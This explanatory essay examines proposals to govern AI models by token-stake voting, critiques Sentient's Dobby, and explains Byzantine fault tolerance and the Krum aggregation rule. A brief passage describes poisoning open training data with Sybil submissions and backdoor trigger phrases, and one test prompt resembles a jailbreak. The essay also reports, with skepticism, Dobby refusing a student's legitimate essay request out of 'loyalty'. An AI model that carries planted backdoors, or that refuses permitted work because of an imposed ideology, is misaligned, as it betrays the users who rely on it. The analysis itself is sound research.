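# Governing AI models by token-stake voting and Byzantine fault tolerance

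## Tokens, stake and the decisions a community could make about a model

Proposals for token-based governance of AI would let a scattered community, rather than the company that trained a model, decide how the model behaves. Members hold tokens, which are units recorded on a shared ledger, and vote in proportion to their stake, meaning the tokens they own or lock up. The computers that keep the ledger follow a consensus protocol, a procedure for agreeing on one record even when some participants lie or send different messages to different parties. Computer scientists call such misbehaviour a Byzantine fault, and a protocol that survives a stated share of it is Byzantine fault tolerant. Most of the proposals come from blockchain projects and from academics who work with them. *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025) makes the central claim that tying a community's decisions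 to its members' stake would protect the process from dishonest participants while "fairly aggregating the values as weighted by the stake".

### A vote by locked tokens

Suppose a hundred people jointly own a chatbot, and users often ask it whether assisted dying should be legal. The chatbot could set out the main arguments on each side or decline to answer. The owners agree to vote on which it should do, with each owner's vote weighted by the number of tokens they have locked up.

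A community that votes by token stake needs a record of who owns what that no single owner can alter. A blockchain is such a record. Many computers, run by different people, each keep a copy and add new entries only when they agree on them. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) explains that the network keeps running even if many of those computers go offline. A token is a transferable unit in the record. Some tokens work as money or give access to a service, while governance tokens carry votes.

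A smart contract can count the owners' votes without a returning officer whom everybody has to trust. It is a program that all the blockchain's computers run and whose result they all record. The owners send tokens to the contract, which holds them and adds up the votes. Tokens locked in this way are called stake. Their owner cannot sell them while they are locked, and under many protocols can lose them for breaking the rules.

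Of 1,000 tokens, Ana holds 400, Ben holds 150, and the other 98 owners share the remaining 450. Ana and Ben want the chatbot to decline the question, and everybody else wants it to give the arguments on both sides. Under token-weighted voting, a member's weight equals the number of tokens they hold. Balietti and colleagues describe this "one token, one vote" principle as the most common in practice. Under stake-weighted voting, only locked tokens count. Ana locks up 100 because she wants to be free to sell the rest, Ben locks up all 150, and the other owners lock up 300 between them. Stake-weighted voting also lets members delegate their voting weight to someone else. Some small owners, with 60 staked tokens among them, have no time to follow the chatbot and delegate to Ben, who knows the technology and votes as he pleases.

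| Rule | Decline | Both sides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 2 | 98 | Both sides |
| Token-weighted | 550 | 450 | Decline |
| Stake-weighted, no delegation | 250 | 300 | Both sides |
| Stake-weighted, with delegation to Ben | 310 | 240 | Decline |

Nobody in the example changes their mind about assisted dying. The chatbot's answer flips with the counting rule and with how many tokens people could spare. (A minimum turnout, or quorum, would add another way for it to flip.)

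A blockchain records accounts rather than people, so it cannot by itself enforce one vote per person. If each account had one vote, someone could open 200 accounts and cast 200 votes. Gaining influence by posing as many participants is called a Sybil attack. Weighting votes by tokens removes the advantage, because 400 tokens spread over 200 accounts carry the same 400 votes, but the other owners still can't tell how many people hold those tokens. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022), in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, an early paper in favour of governing AI this way, concede that one person with many accounts can keep up an illusion of distributed ownership, and that a coordinated group could acquire enough tokens to take control outright.

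After the vote, somebody has to check that the chatbot behaves as decided. Validators do this kind of work. They check or score what others do, and their influence depends on their stake. The sanction is slashing, the automatic confiscation of some or all of a participant's stake after a proven violation. Oh and colleagues give an example close to the owners' problem. A firm that wants to run a community's model deposits stake and promises not to change the model's values. If others prove that the firm retrained the model to refuse anything political, it loses the deposit. Slashing therefore requires a rule whose violation can be proven. Ana broke no rule by voting for silence, so she keeps her stake even if the other owners dislike her vote.

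The hundred owners have now formed a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), a group that decides by votes recorded or enforced through smart contracts. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that DAOs have run protocols worth billions of dollars for more than a decade. Giulia Fanti and Ari Juels edited the survey for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), an academic research group. DAOs vary in how autonomous they are. Some count votes on the blockchain, and a smart contract carries out the result. Others vote on a separate platform, such as Snapshot, to avoid transaction fees, and rely on someone to carry out the result. Many also have a security council, a small group of trusted signers who can overturn a vote.

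In Balietti and colleagues' example of the fully automatic version, members vote to change the fee an application charges, and the contract that sets the fee changes with the vote. A vote on how a chatbot answers questions about assisted dying doesn't change the model in this way. The model runs on computers elsewhere, and the enforcement gap is the lack of any automatic connection between the recorded vote and those computers.

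### How a model acquires its behaviour

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the strengths of the connections in a neural network, so an engineer can't change an answer by editing a line of code. Developers set the weights by training the model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, describes these stages. Developers first collect and filter data. In pre-training, they then run the network through billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge.

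Post-training refines what the model does with that knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples. For the hundred owners, these might be a few hundred sample answers about assisted dying. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's outputs, and training rewards the outputs they prefer and penalises the others. Constitutional AI is a variant in which people write principles and the AI system itself gives feedback based on them. Developers then add other software around the finished model, such as filters that block harmful inputs or outputs.

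Someone therefore has to turn a vote into examples, ratings or written principles before it can affect the weights, and whoever does this has a good deal of discretion. For example, a rule such as "Set out the main arguments on each side" doesn't specify which arguments are the main ones or how many sides there are.

At present the developer usually makes the decisions about a model and turns them into training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a well-documented case because it publishes the document it trains on. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people by name as authors, alongside several Claude models and many other contributors, and thanks sixteen outside commenters, among them a bishop and a law professor. Anthropic explains in its announcement that Claude uses the document to generate training material: conversations in which the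 constitution might matter, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. An earlier version was a list of standalone principles, while the new one mostly gives reasons, in the hope that the model will apply them to situations no rule covers.

Anthropic has already decided the hundred owners' question. Askell and colleagues want Claude by default to give balanced information on political questions, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and not volunteer political opinions. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn off this balance, for instance to produce one-sided material for debate practice. Outsiders commented on their document but had no vote on it. Where Anthropic, operators and users disagree about safety, the company's official decision processes "get the final say", subject to outside constraints such as regulation.

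The same authors count an illegitimate seizure of power by a group using AI among the worst catastrophes, and they name their employer, Anthropic, as a possible culprit. To guard against this, they want to train Claude to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks, and to maintain internal checks on how the company trains and deploys it. Advocates of token voting have a similar worry about concentrated power, but they want the final say to rest outside the company.

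### Which decisions suit a vote

Allen and colleagues focus on training because that is when a model's capabilities and behaviour take shape. They sort the decisions involved into data, modelling and evaluation, though few people would want to vote on every step.

The choice of training data affects a model's later behaviour and biases, so it involves trade-offs between values, and a range of voices could help. But pre-training uses so much data that a community probably couldn't give meaningful input on it. Community control is more useful in fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller. The hundred owners could read every sample answer about assisted dying, but not all the web pages from which the base model learned what assisted dying is. They might still vote on rules for filtering those pages, such as which sources to leave out, but they would have to judge a rule's effects without seeing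 most of what it removes.

Allen and colleagues see no good case for a vote on modelling decisions such as the number of layers in a network or the design of its attention mechanism, the component that picks out the relevant parts of an input. Other modelling decisions influence the model's values and biases, and they think diverse input on these could make a model safer and closer to what its users want. In *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, a position paper from the MIT Media Lab, Singh, Lu and colleagues would let smart contracts enforce routine matters such as how long to keep data, but would put major changes of architecture to a vote. Allen and colleagues' position seems better for most architectural questions, because the typical owner has no basis for a view on them, though a change that doubled the cost of running the chatbot would be an exception.

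Evaluating a model takes both technical and moral judgment at every stage. Someone has to choose the tests, decide what testers should look for when they try to provoke bad behaviour, and set the score a model must reach before release. According to the survey, community input could be valuable in all of these decisions, but each is technical enough to limit how much control a community could practically have.

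A decision is better suited to a vote if it depends on what people value than if it depends on how the technology works. The best candidates are therefore decisions about alignment, meaning which values a model should follow and which harms it should avoid. For example, engineering skill can't settle whether a chatbot should discuss assisted dying.

Even for those decisions, the people who take part may not resemble the people affected. Allen and colleagues expect the technical complexity of model development to discourage non-experts and leave effective power with a technical minority. Clifton and colleagues cite an informal survey of 422 DAO participants in which 79% were men aged between 20 and 40. The sample is weak and several years old, but it does not show the cross-section of humanity that the case for decentralised control requires.

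### The case for decentralised control

The advocates mainly object to how few people control AI models. Oh and colleagues write that "a few companies decided which data to use and build these models", and that those companies' internal teams then decided which parts of the data would shape the models' values. Singh and colleagues see "an unreasonable burden on a small group of individuals" who deploy AI for everyone else. Clifton and colleagues fear systems built to "a narrow and limited set of moral-views", and cite as evidence a 2018 petition by some 4,000 Google employees against the use of their technology in autonomous warfare, after which management gave up one military contract. The employees had no voting power, so management remained free to reverse the decision, and no strict company-wide policy followed. The argument is that a vote by the employees would have been binding in a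 DAO.

A vote would be binding if the voters controlled what they voted on. At Google, management ran the computers, and because of the enforcement gap, somebody in a similar position would also run a DAO's model.

A related hope is that no single party could act as censor. Oh and colleagues write that "there should be no censorship" in the training process they want, and that anyone should be able to add a model loyal to their own values. On a blockchain, no central authority can block or reverse a transaction, as Balietti and colleagues point out, but this protection covers only entries in the ledger. It ensures that the contract counts the small owners' votes on assisted dying, yet the chatbot still falls silent in two of the four tallies above. Oh and colleagues would presumably answer that the losers can build their own chatbot. Allen and colleagues take that possibility seriously, since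 good open models that anyone can fine-tune make it increasingly realistic for different communities to govern different variants.

The advocates' most modest argument, and perhaps their most solid, is for a public record. Clifton and colleagues propose logging a model's retraining and code changes on a blockchain, where nobody can quietly delete them. They would also log accidents, much as aviation shares its failures. Allen and colleagues add a permanent history of the principles a community chose for its model and how those principles changed. Someone can still write a false entry in a tamper-proof log, so the log would show what people reported about training, not necessarily what they did. Publication also does not require tokens. Anthropic, for example, put its constitution online for anyone to read or reuse.

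Clifton and colleagues acknowledge that openness also carries a risk. If a DAO discovered a dangerous technique and had to decide whether to pursue it, it would have to describe the technique to its voters, and any of them could leak it.

The people making this case have an interest in it. Clifton and colleagues worked at Algovera, which funded their paper and which they cite as an example of blockchain governance in action. Oh and colleagues write for Sentient, which is building a platform of the kind they recommend. Allen and colleagues conclude that community governance of alignment "has been explored but not put into practice". Their conclusion is more telling because they are far from hostile to blockchains. Many of them belong to IC3, several work at blockchain companies, and one, Viswanath, also co-wrote *Training AI to be Loyal*.

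In the Collective Constitutional AI project, which involved Anthropic, members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on a standard set. Google DeepMind tested language models that draft statements a divided group could accept, and OpenAI funded experiments in democratic input. One of those experiments, Inclusive.AI, used DAO mechanisms and studied how the distribution of tokens affected outcomes and people's sense of fairness. Blockchain projects have given communities less say over the model itself. Allen and colleagues report that Bittensor, a network for decentralised AI, uses token-weighted voting to govern its subnetworks and distribute rewards, while Modulus Labs and Giza are exploring DAOs that govern technical settings but not the models.

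The exact barriers are hard to pin down, according to the survey. The experiments ran into shifting public opinion, skewed selection of participants and the difficulty of combining views on polarising issues. Developers have little commercial reason to give up control, and even companies with unusual, public-minded corporate structures have given in to the investors and suppliers who control the computing power they need. A community that overcame these barriers would still need proof that a developer had trained the model as the vote required, and Allen and colleagues judge that existing methods for verifying training fall far short of what is needed for the most advanced models.

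## The proposal to align a model with its token holders

Oh and colleagues define a loyal model as one that its community owns, aligns and controls. Ownership means that nobody can use the model without the community's approval, and that members share what it earns. Alignment means that the model's values match the community's consensus. Control covers only fixed functions that members build into the model, so that a certain input always produces a certain kind of output. For example, the hundred owners of the chatbot might want it to give a helpline number every time a user mentions suicide. That would be control, whereas the balance of its answers about assisted dying would be a matter of alignment.

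Oh and colleagues use AlphaProof, Google's system for proving theorems, as their example of the two working together. A language model suggests proofs, and Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks every step. AlphaProof is an odd example of loyalty to a community, since a company owns it, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge.

### Training as a form of consensus

Oh and colleagues begin their case for using blockchains with an analogy, describing religion as consensus on beliefs, money as consensus on value and elections as consensus on leadership. Blockchains produce consensus on a ledger. Oh and colleagues argue that training a language model is also a form of consensus. If you ask many people how a sentence should continue, you get many answers, and a model trained on internet text learns how likely each one is. Its output about a religion therefore reflects what people have written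 about that religion online.

They also find a kind of fault tolerance in training. Developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent. The computer takes a small random batch of examples, calculates how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors on them, adjusts the weights slightly in that direction and moves on to another batch. Each example contributes only a little, so a few bad ones do little harm.

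The analogy is loose, because the computers that keep a ledger must agree on one record, while a model can give some probability to each of several conflicting answers. Averaging also works best when errors point in different directions, but someone who wants to corrupt a model will choose examples that all push it the same way. Oh and colleagues seem to accept this, because they ask for protections that ordinary training lacks. Their new "training consensus" has to be open to contributions from anyone, tolerate Byzantine faults, let the community prove that it owns the model, and produce values that survive both hostile prompts and further fine-tuning.

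### Keeping malicious data out of an open process

Oh and colleagues point out that openness and fault tolerance conflict. Suppose the hundred owners let anyone submit sample answers about assisted dying. A Sybil attacker could submit 200 versions of the same one-sided answer. Another attacker could plant a backdoor, a set of examples that look harmless individually but train the model to behave differently whenever a prompt contains a trigger phrase. A trusted committee could screen the submissions, but it would then decide what the model learns, which the owners set out to avoid.

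Oh and colleagues offer two remedies based on proof of stake, a class of methods that tie a participant's influence to the tokens they lock up. One is a "decentralized staked filtering mechanism" and the other is staked submission "with possible challenges". They describe both in a single sentence and don't specify a protocol.

A staked filter for the chatbot might let owners vote on each submission, with votes weighted by stake. Ana and Ben, who together hold 310 of the 550 staked votes, could reject every sample answer that presents both sides of the debate. They would then be setting the chatbot's policy through a filter meant to stop attacks, which would be less visible than an open vote.

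Under staked submission, a contributor would lock up a deposit with each batch of examples. The batch would enter the training set unless somebody challenged it in time, and the contributor would lose the deposit if a challenge succeeded. People would need to judge only the disputed batches, but someone would still have to notice the backdoor. Apart from Ana and Ben, the owners hold between four and five tokens each on average, so a deposit large enough to deter a determined attacker might exclude most of them.

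A bigger difficulty is who judges a challenge. Blockchains already settle disputes about computations. Allen and colleagues describe systems in which, when two parties disagree about a program's result, a smart contract narrows the dispute to one instruction and runs it to see who is right. A sample answer about assisted dying has no equivalent instruction to run. If the stakers judge the challenge, they can take a contributor's deposit because they dislike the contributor's opinion. Oh and colleagues don't say who would decide, or what would count as malicious.

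### Campaigns weighted by stake

Filtering out bad data doesn't settle whose values the model should reflect. Oh and colleagues propose campaigns, run on smart contracts, that would collect members' opinions, weight them by stake and turn them into material for fine-tuning. At one point they write as though this already happens, but they later describe it as the next milestone and list the problems that remain. The weights on members' answers have to protect against Byzantine members and reflect what each owner has committed. The questions have to capture the community's consensus while keeping the training efficient.

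Members would also have to state their values in a form that both people and language models can interpret, because a language model would act as judge during training. It would score how far the model being trained strays from the community's values, and developers would use the scores to generate harder prompts. One sample prompt begins "Pretend you lost your life savings to crypto" and asks for an attack on Bitcoin. A model aligned with a pro-crypto community should resist this prompt.

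Oh and colleagues also want data to earn more reward and weight the more it improves the model's performance. They discuss this mainly in relation to control, where the aim is skill at a task, but one example can affect both skill and values. If an owner with four tokens writes the best sample answers on assisted dying, weighting those answers by stake gives a very different result from weighting them by usefulness.

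### What Sentient built

Oh and colleagues use Dobby, a family of chatbots that favour personal freedom and cryptocurrency, to demonstrate alignment. Sentient made the chatbots by fine-tuning two of Meta's openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have about 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The data included material on crypto and libertarian thought, general instructions to preserve skills such as maths and coding, and examples meant to keep the models safe. Some of it came from Sentient's white paper on model ownership. Oh and colleagues write that they gathered the data in a small campaign "without smart contracts". The demonstration therefore tests whether fine-tuning can give a model firm opinions, but not the stake-weighted part of the proposal.

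Users did get a vote, but only on the model's tone. Sentient first released two 8B versions with different personalities, "Leashed" and "Unhinged". According to the model card for one of them, *Dobby-Mini-Leashed-Llama-3.1-8B*, community feedback would steer the 70B version. In Block by Block's podcast interview *Vivek Kolli on Decentralizing AI*, Kolli, the chief of staff at Sentient's foundation, says that people tried both versions for a week and voted for the one whose tone they preferred, and that Sentient used the winner as the seed for the 70B. The ruder version evidently won, since the 70B is also called "Unhinged".

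Both candidates already favoured crypto and personal freedom, so the vote offered no choice of values. Kolli doesn't mention weighting votes by tokens, and Sentient's own token, SENT, did not yet exist. He calls the vote a very small instance of community building, and says Sentient hopes eventually to train on data that users supply. That is hard to reconcile with the "community-driven" data that Oh and colleagues describe, unless the community was a small group.

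The fine-tuning does seem to have produced firm opinions. In Sentient's *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B*, the card for the larger model, Sentient defines loyalty as keeping an allegiance to freedom and crypto "even under immense duress". In one example, a student will fail a class without an essay criticising freedom of religion. Dobby refuses to help and suggests a thesis defending it. In another, the user asks for an economics professor's opening statement on why crypto is worthless. GPT-4o writes it, while Dobby defends Bitcoin. (Some libertarians might wonder why a model loyal to freedom won't help a student argue an unpopular thesis.)

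Dobby kept most of the original Llama's general abilities. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, was 0.854, down from Llama's 0.934, but its scores on four other benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly. Sentient also reports that Dobby held to pro-freedom positions much better than Llama on a test that Sentient wrote. On Sorry-Bench, a test of harmful requests, Dobby lost some guardrails, such as those on profanity and financial advice, but still resisted dangerous and criminal requests. None of these tests measures whether the community shares Dobby's opinions.

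On the same model card, Sentient describes the 70B model as the first that is "community-owned, community-built, community-aligned, and community-controlled". Further down, it uses the future tense, promising that the community "will own Dobby" and govern it through feedback, voting and data. Meta's licence also binds everyone who uses the model, which limits the community's ownership in ways it cannot change by voting.

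The first step towards that ownership was a campaign to distribute NFTs, unique tokens that their holders could later use to claim part-ownership of Dobby. In February 2025, Sentient (2025) announced that 650,000 people had taken part. Participants had to pass a randomised IQ test to prove "both their humanity and intelligence", so Sentient was using a test, rather than a staked deposit, to keep out fake identities. Admitting people by IQ also makes the community an unusual sample of the public.

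### Tokens and votes since Dobby

In June 2025 Sentient released Dobby Plus and said that input from more than two million users had shaped it. CryptoSlate's *Sentient's AI chatbot Dobby Plus challenges OpenAI with open-source, user-governed AI model* reports that voting rights for users were still a plan at that point, four months after Sentient had called the 70B model "community-controlled".

Sentient has since defined voting rights over its platform, but not over a model's values. Its token, SENT, launched in May 2025, according to CoinDesk's *Sentient*. Holders who stake SENT can vote in the Sentient DAO on how the protocol distributes token rewards, spends its treasury and upgrades its software. There seems to be no public record of SENT holders voting on anything so far.

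SENT holders could still influence models indirectly. Sentient's network consists of "artifacts", meaning models, agents, data sources and tools, and holders can stake SENT on the ones they favour. Coinone's *센티언트(SENT)* (2026), a Korean exchange's summary of the token's terms, includes Dobby among the artifacts. An artifact with more stake receives more rewards, although usage, revenue and the votes of AI experts also count. Holders could therefore support a model whose values they like without voting on those values. This would suit Kolli, who thinks an unbiased model is impossible and wants many models whose biases are obvious to users. But stakers also earn a share of the returns, so a model with unpopular opinions and good revenue could attract plenty of stake.

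Coinone also gives the allocation of the tokens:

| Recipients | Share of SENT |
|---|---|
| Community initiatives and giveaways | 44% |
| Team | 22% |
| Ecosystem and research, including the foundation's operations | 19.55% |
| Investors | 12.45% |
| Public sale | 2% |

Sentient counts all tokens except the team's and investors' as the community's share, 65.55% of the total. The team and investors receive nothing for the first year, and their tokens then unlock over several years. If they eventually staked all of their 34.45% and voted together, holders of the giveaway and public-sale tokens would have to stake about three quarters of their 46% to match them. This excludes the ecosystem tokens, which might change the result if the foundation could vote using those tokens.

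Sentient now appears to be focusing on other work. Sentient Foundation (2026) announced in November that its new head of product would concentrate on self-improving AI and on model provenance, meaning proof of where a model came from. Its list of research projects does not include Dobby.

### Other designs

Consensus Sentry, a project on the Internet Computer blockchain platform, would let token holders vote on safety rules rather than on a model's values. Its *Decentralized Governance for AI Safety* describes a process in which anyone who stakes at least 100 of the project's CST tokens can propose a new rule, a change to an existing rule or a different enforcement setting. Token holders vote on each proposal, and smart contracts automatically put approved ones into effect. The rules appear to work as guardrails around an AI system rather than as part of its training. If so, a vote could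 take effect without retraining a model, but only where the system's operator had agreed to use the guardrails. Consensus Sentry provides a template for proposals but no examples of rules that token holders have passed or of AI systems that follow them, so it may exist only as a design.

Inclusive.AI, the OpenAI-funded experiment, used DAO voting to try to involve underserved groups. Allen and colleagues note that it and similar efforts used blockchain methods mainly for voting and did not explore what automatic enforcement or a permanent record could add.

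Allen and colleagues sketch their own design, in which a community votes on how to train a model and the developer puts up a stake. The developer would lose the stake if it failed to prove that the training followed the vote. The design has not been built because such proofs are not available. Oh and colleagues instead require the stake from the firm that runs the finished model.

### The argument for stake, reconstructed

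Oh and colleagues never set out their argument for stake step by step. The following reconstruction draws on their paper and on what token-voting projects commonly assume:

1. Members who hold more tokens have more reason to want a good outcome.
2. Stake makes fake identities costly.
3. The result is safe as long as hostile members hold less than a threshold share of the stake.
4. A stake-weighted result represents the community's values.
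5. The community can enforce the result on the model.

If all five hold, stake gives a community a secure and fair way to decide what its model values.

The paper leaves its premise about incentives mostly implicit. Owners share the model's earnings, so a large holder loses more if the model fails. Allen and colleagues describe a similar intuition behind token-weighted voting in general, and Sentient appeals to this intuition when it locks up the team's tokens to align the team's long-term goals with the community's. "A good outcome" could mean a valuable token or a model with good values, but the premise has to be about a model with good values.

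Oh and colleagues are more explicit about fake identities, since they say a fault-tolerant process must prevent Sybil attacks. They also promise Byzantine fault tolerance, but they don't say how much hostile stake the process could withstand, or what would count as a fault in a vote about values.

Whether a stake-weighted result represents the community depends on who belongs to that community. Oh and colleagues object that a model with a single corporate owner misrepresents "the community that uses the model", but they want a model that reflects "the community who own the model". The premise that the result represents the community is close to true by definition if the community means the owners, weighted by what they own, but it needs evidence if the community includes users or people affected by the model's answers.

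The proposal relies for enforcement on deposits made by the firms that run the model and on fingerprints, which are hidden prompts and responses that identify a copy. Sentient (2026) has since reported that a skilled attacker could evade nearly all of the ten fingerprinting methods it tested, including its own.

Security and fair representation depend on different assumptions, so a community could have one without the other. In the chatbot's stake-weighted vote with delegation, nobody faked an identity or broke a rule, but the result went against 98 of the 100 owners.

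## What Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees in a vote

The idea that a result is safe as long as hostile members stay below a threshold comes from research on unreliable computers. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes an army camped around an enemy city, with a general in charge of each division. The generals communicate only by messenger and must all attack or all retreat, but some of them are traitors. A simple majority vote can fail because, when the vote is close, a traitor can tell half the generals that he votes to attack and the other half that he votes to retreat, so that only part of the army attacks.

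Lamport and colleagues' solution handles one general's vote at a time. That general acts as commander and sends his vote to the others, his lieutenants, who compare what they received. Computer scientists now usually ask for three properties:

- **Agreement:** all loyal lieutenants settle on the same value, even if the commander is a traitor.
- **Validity:** if the commander is loyal, they settle on the value he sent.
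- **Termination:** every loyal lieutenant eventually settles on some value.

For the hundred owners of the chatbot, agreement means every honest computer has the same record of Ana's ballot. Validity means the record shows the ballot she cast, and termination means the count finishes.

### Why the limit is one third

Three generals can't reliably coordinate if even one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell which of the other two is lying. He has to attack, since the commander may be loyal. For the same reason, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat if the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

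Four generals can agree even if one is a traitor. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions, one from the commander and one from the other loyal lieutenant. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants have the same three versions and so make the same decision. In general, n generals can cope with f traitors only if n ≥ 3f + 1.

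This bound assumes that a lieutenant can lie about what the commander told him. Lamport and colleagues show that the problem is solvable with any number of traitors if the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature. Blockchain participants sign their messages, but that alone doesn't remove the bound, because the result also assumes that the generals can tell when a message is missing. On the internet, a computer that hasn't answered may be hostile or just slow.

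*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol for this setting, known as PBFT, that runs a service on several computers called replicas. A user sends a request to one replica, the primary, which numbers it and forwards it to the others. The replicas check with one another that they all have the same request under that number. A replica carries out the request once 2f + 1 replicas, including itself, have committed to it. The user accepts an answer when f + 1 replicas return it, because at least one of them must be working correctly. Castro and Liskov built a file system this way that ran only 3% slower than a standard one.

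PBFT needs more than 3f replicas to tolerate f faulty ones. Since f of the n replicas may never answer, it has to proceed with n − f answers. The silent replicas may be correct but slow, in which case f of the answers received could be false. The correct answers, at least n − 2f of them, must outnumber the f false ones, so n must be greater than 3f. Under this condition PBFT never confirms conflicting results, however slow the network is. It needs messages to arrive reasonably promptly only to make progress.

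### The same arithmetic with stake

*Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) applies these ideas to Ethereum, a large blockchain. Casper weights votes by deposit instead of counting computers, and confirms a result when validators with at least two thirds of the total deposit have voted for it.

Suppose validators have deposited 100 units of stake and a result needs 67 units to pass. Two conflicting results would need 134 units of votes between them, so at least 34 units would have to support both. If hostile validators hold at most 33 units, at least one of those 34 belongs to an honest validator. Honest validators never vote for two conflicting results, so at most one result can pass.

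This protection fails when the hostile stake reaches 34. Suppose the 66 honest units split evenly, perhaps because messages between the two halves are slow. The attackers add their 34 units to both sides, and both results reach the quorum of 67. Some computers then record that the chatbot will decline questions about assisted dying, while others record that it will give both sides. The attackers could also stay silent, which would leave the honest validators one unit short of a quorum, and no result would pass. Li and Mazières write in *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* that traditional protocols "make no guarantees whatsoever" beyond the limit.

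A higher quorum would make it harder to confirm conflicting results but easier to block a vote. With a quorum of 80 out of 100 units, attackers would need 60 units to get two conflicting results confirmed, but only 21 to block any result.

Casper also makes double voting expensive. Anyone who finds two signed votes that break its rules can submit them to the blockchain and earn a small fee, and the offender loses its entire deposit. Confirming two conflicting results therefore costs the attackers at least a third of all deposits. A validator can be penalized only while its deposit is held, so Buterin and Griffith lock a departing validator's deposit for about four months. Users also have to check the ledger every month or two, because validators who have already withdrawn their deposits could otherwise show them a false history. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020) reports that researchers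 have checked Casper's guarantees in Coq, a program that verifies proofs.

The arithmetic counts each unit of stake as a separate possible fault, but units controlled by one person can fail together. Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently, and they recommend different software, passwords and administrators for each one. Suppose the hundred owners ran their own ledger with their 550 staked tokens. Ben would control 210 of them, or 38%, including those that others delegated to him. He could stop every vote by switching off his computer, and a thief with his password would control more than the one-third limit.

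### Voters and validators

Most DAOs vote through a smart contract on an existing blockchain, whose validators usually stake a different token. In PBFT's terms, those validators are the replicas and the DAO's members are users of the service. The one-third limit applies to the validators, so it doesn't restrict how much of the DAO's own token a hostile member can hold.

In Castro and Liskov's system, everyone sees the same record of what malicious users did, however many there are. They note that a malicious user can still "write garbage data to some shared file", and every replica will then store the same garbage. Their remedy is access control, which refuses requests from users who have no right to make them, but in a token vote anyone with tokens has that right.

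The voting rule, not the consensus protocol, therefore determines how much a hostile bloc can do. Suppose hostile members hold 33 of 100 units of stake in a simple majority vote on whether a chatbot should give both sides of the assisted dying debate or decline the question. The honest stake splits 49 to 18 in favour of giving both sides. The hostile members join the 18, and the vote is 51 to 49 for declining. A hostile share that the consensus protocol would tolerate has outvoted almost three quarters of the honest stake.

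Lamport and colleagues distinguished agreeing on a plan from agreeing on a good one. They also wanted to stop a few traitors from making the army adopt a bad plan, but they didn't try to define a bad plan and settled for a robust method such as majority voting. A few traitors can change a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That seems reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but it doesn't cover the 49 to 18 split, where the hostile bloc is large. An even split on assisted dying also doesn't show that both answers are acceptable, since each half may find the other's answer appalling.

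In all these protocols, a fault is a departure from the procedure, such as signing two conflicting votes or failing to respond. An owner who votes for the chatbot to discourage all medical treatment is not faulty, because the ballot is valid. An owner who took money from a lobby group to vote for silence is not faulty either, because the bribed ballot looks like any other. A conscientious validator whose computer crashes does count as faulty.

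The protocol guarantees that everyone records the same tally of valid ballots, but not that the winning answer is wise or fair, or that the people who voted for it believe in it.

### Krum and malicious contributions

Machine learning researchers use "Byzantine" for a different problem, which is closer to what Oh and colleagues need. In distributed training, many computers, called workers, each calculate from their own data how the model's weights should change. A server combines these proposed changes into one. Here everyone may agree on what each worker sent, and the question is how to combine the contributions when some are malicious. (Bittensor's Yuma Consensus, which combines validators' scores by stake, also has more in common with this problem than with PBFT.)

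The usual way to combine contributions is to average them. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that one attacker who knows the other contributions can set the average to any value. A natural alternative is to choose the contribution closest to all the others. Two attackers working together can defeat this method. One submits an extreme point to drag the group's centre away, and the other submits a point near the new centre so that it is chosen.

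Blanchard and colleagues' solution, Krum, ignores the most distant contributions. (They named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire.) It works as follows:

1. Decide how many attackers, f, the rule should withstand among n contributors. Krum requires n > 2f + 2.
2. Measure the squared distance from each contribution to every other.
3. For each contribution, add up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances. The total is its score.
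4. Use the contribution with the lowest score and discard the rest.

A real contribution contains one number for each weight in the model, but a single number is enough to show the effect. Suppose seven owners rate how fully the chatbot should discuss assisted dying, from 0 (decline) to 10 (discuss everything), and one of them is an attacker who submits 100. With n = 7 and f = 2, each score is the sum of three squared distances.

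| Contribution | Three smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 1, 1, 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 1, 1, 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 1, 25, 36 | 62 |
| 1 | 1, 36, 49 | 86 |
| 100 | 8,281, 8,464, 8,464 | 25,209 |

Krum chooses 8. The plain average would be about 19, which is outside the scale, so Krum has kept the attacker from distorting the result. But it has also discarded the answers of the two owners who sincerely wanted the chatbot to say little. The average of the six sincere answers is 5.8. If those two owners had answered 4 and 5 instead of 1 and 2, Krum would still have chosen 8.

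Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest workers draw their data from the same source, so each contribution is a noisy estimate of the same correct change. A contribution far from the rest is then probably malicious or unlucky, and the model loses little by ignoring it. They even list biases in how data is distributed among workers as a possible cause of Byzantine failures. The assumption is wrong when the contributions express people's values, because the owner who answered 1 wasn't trying to estimate 8.

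### When honest contributors disagree

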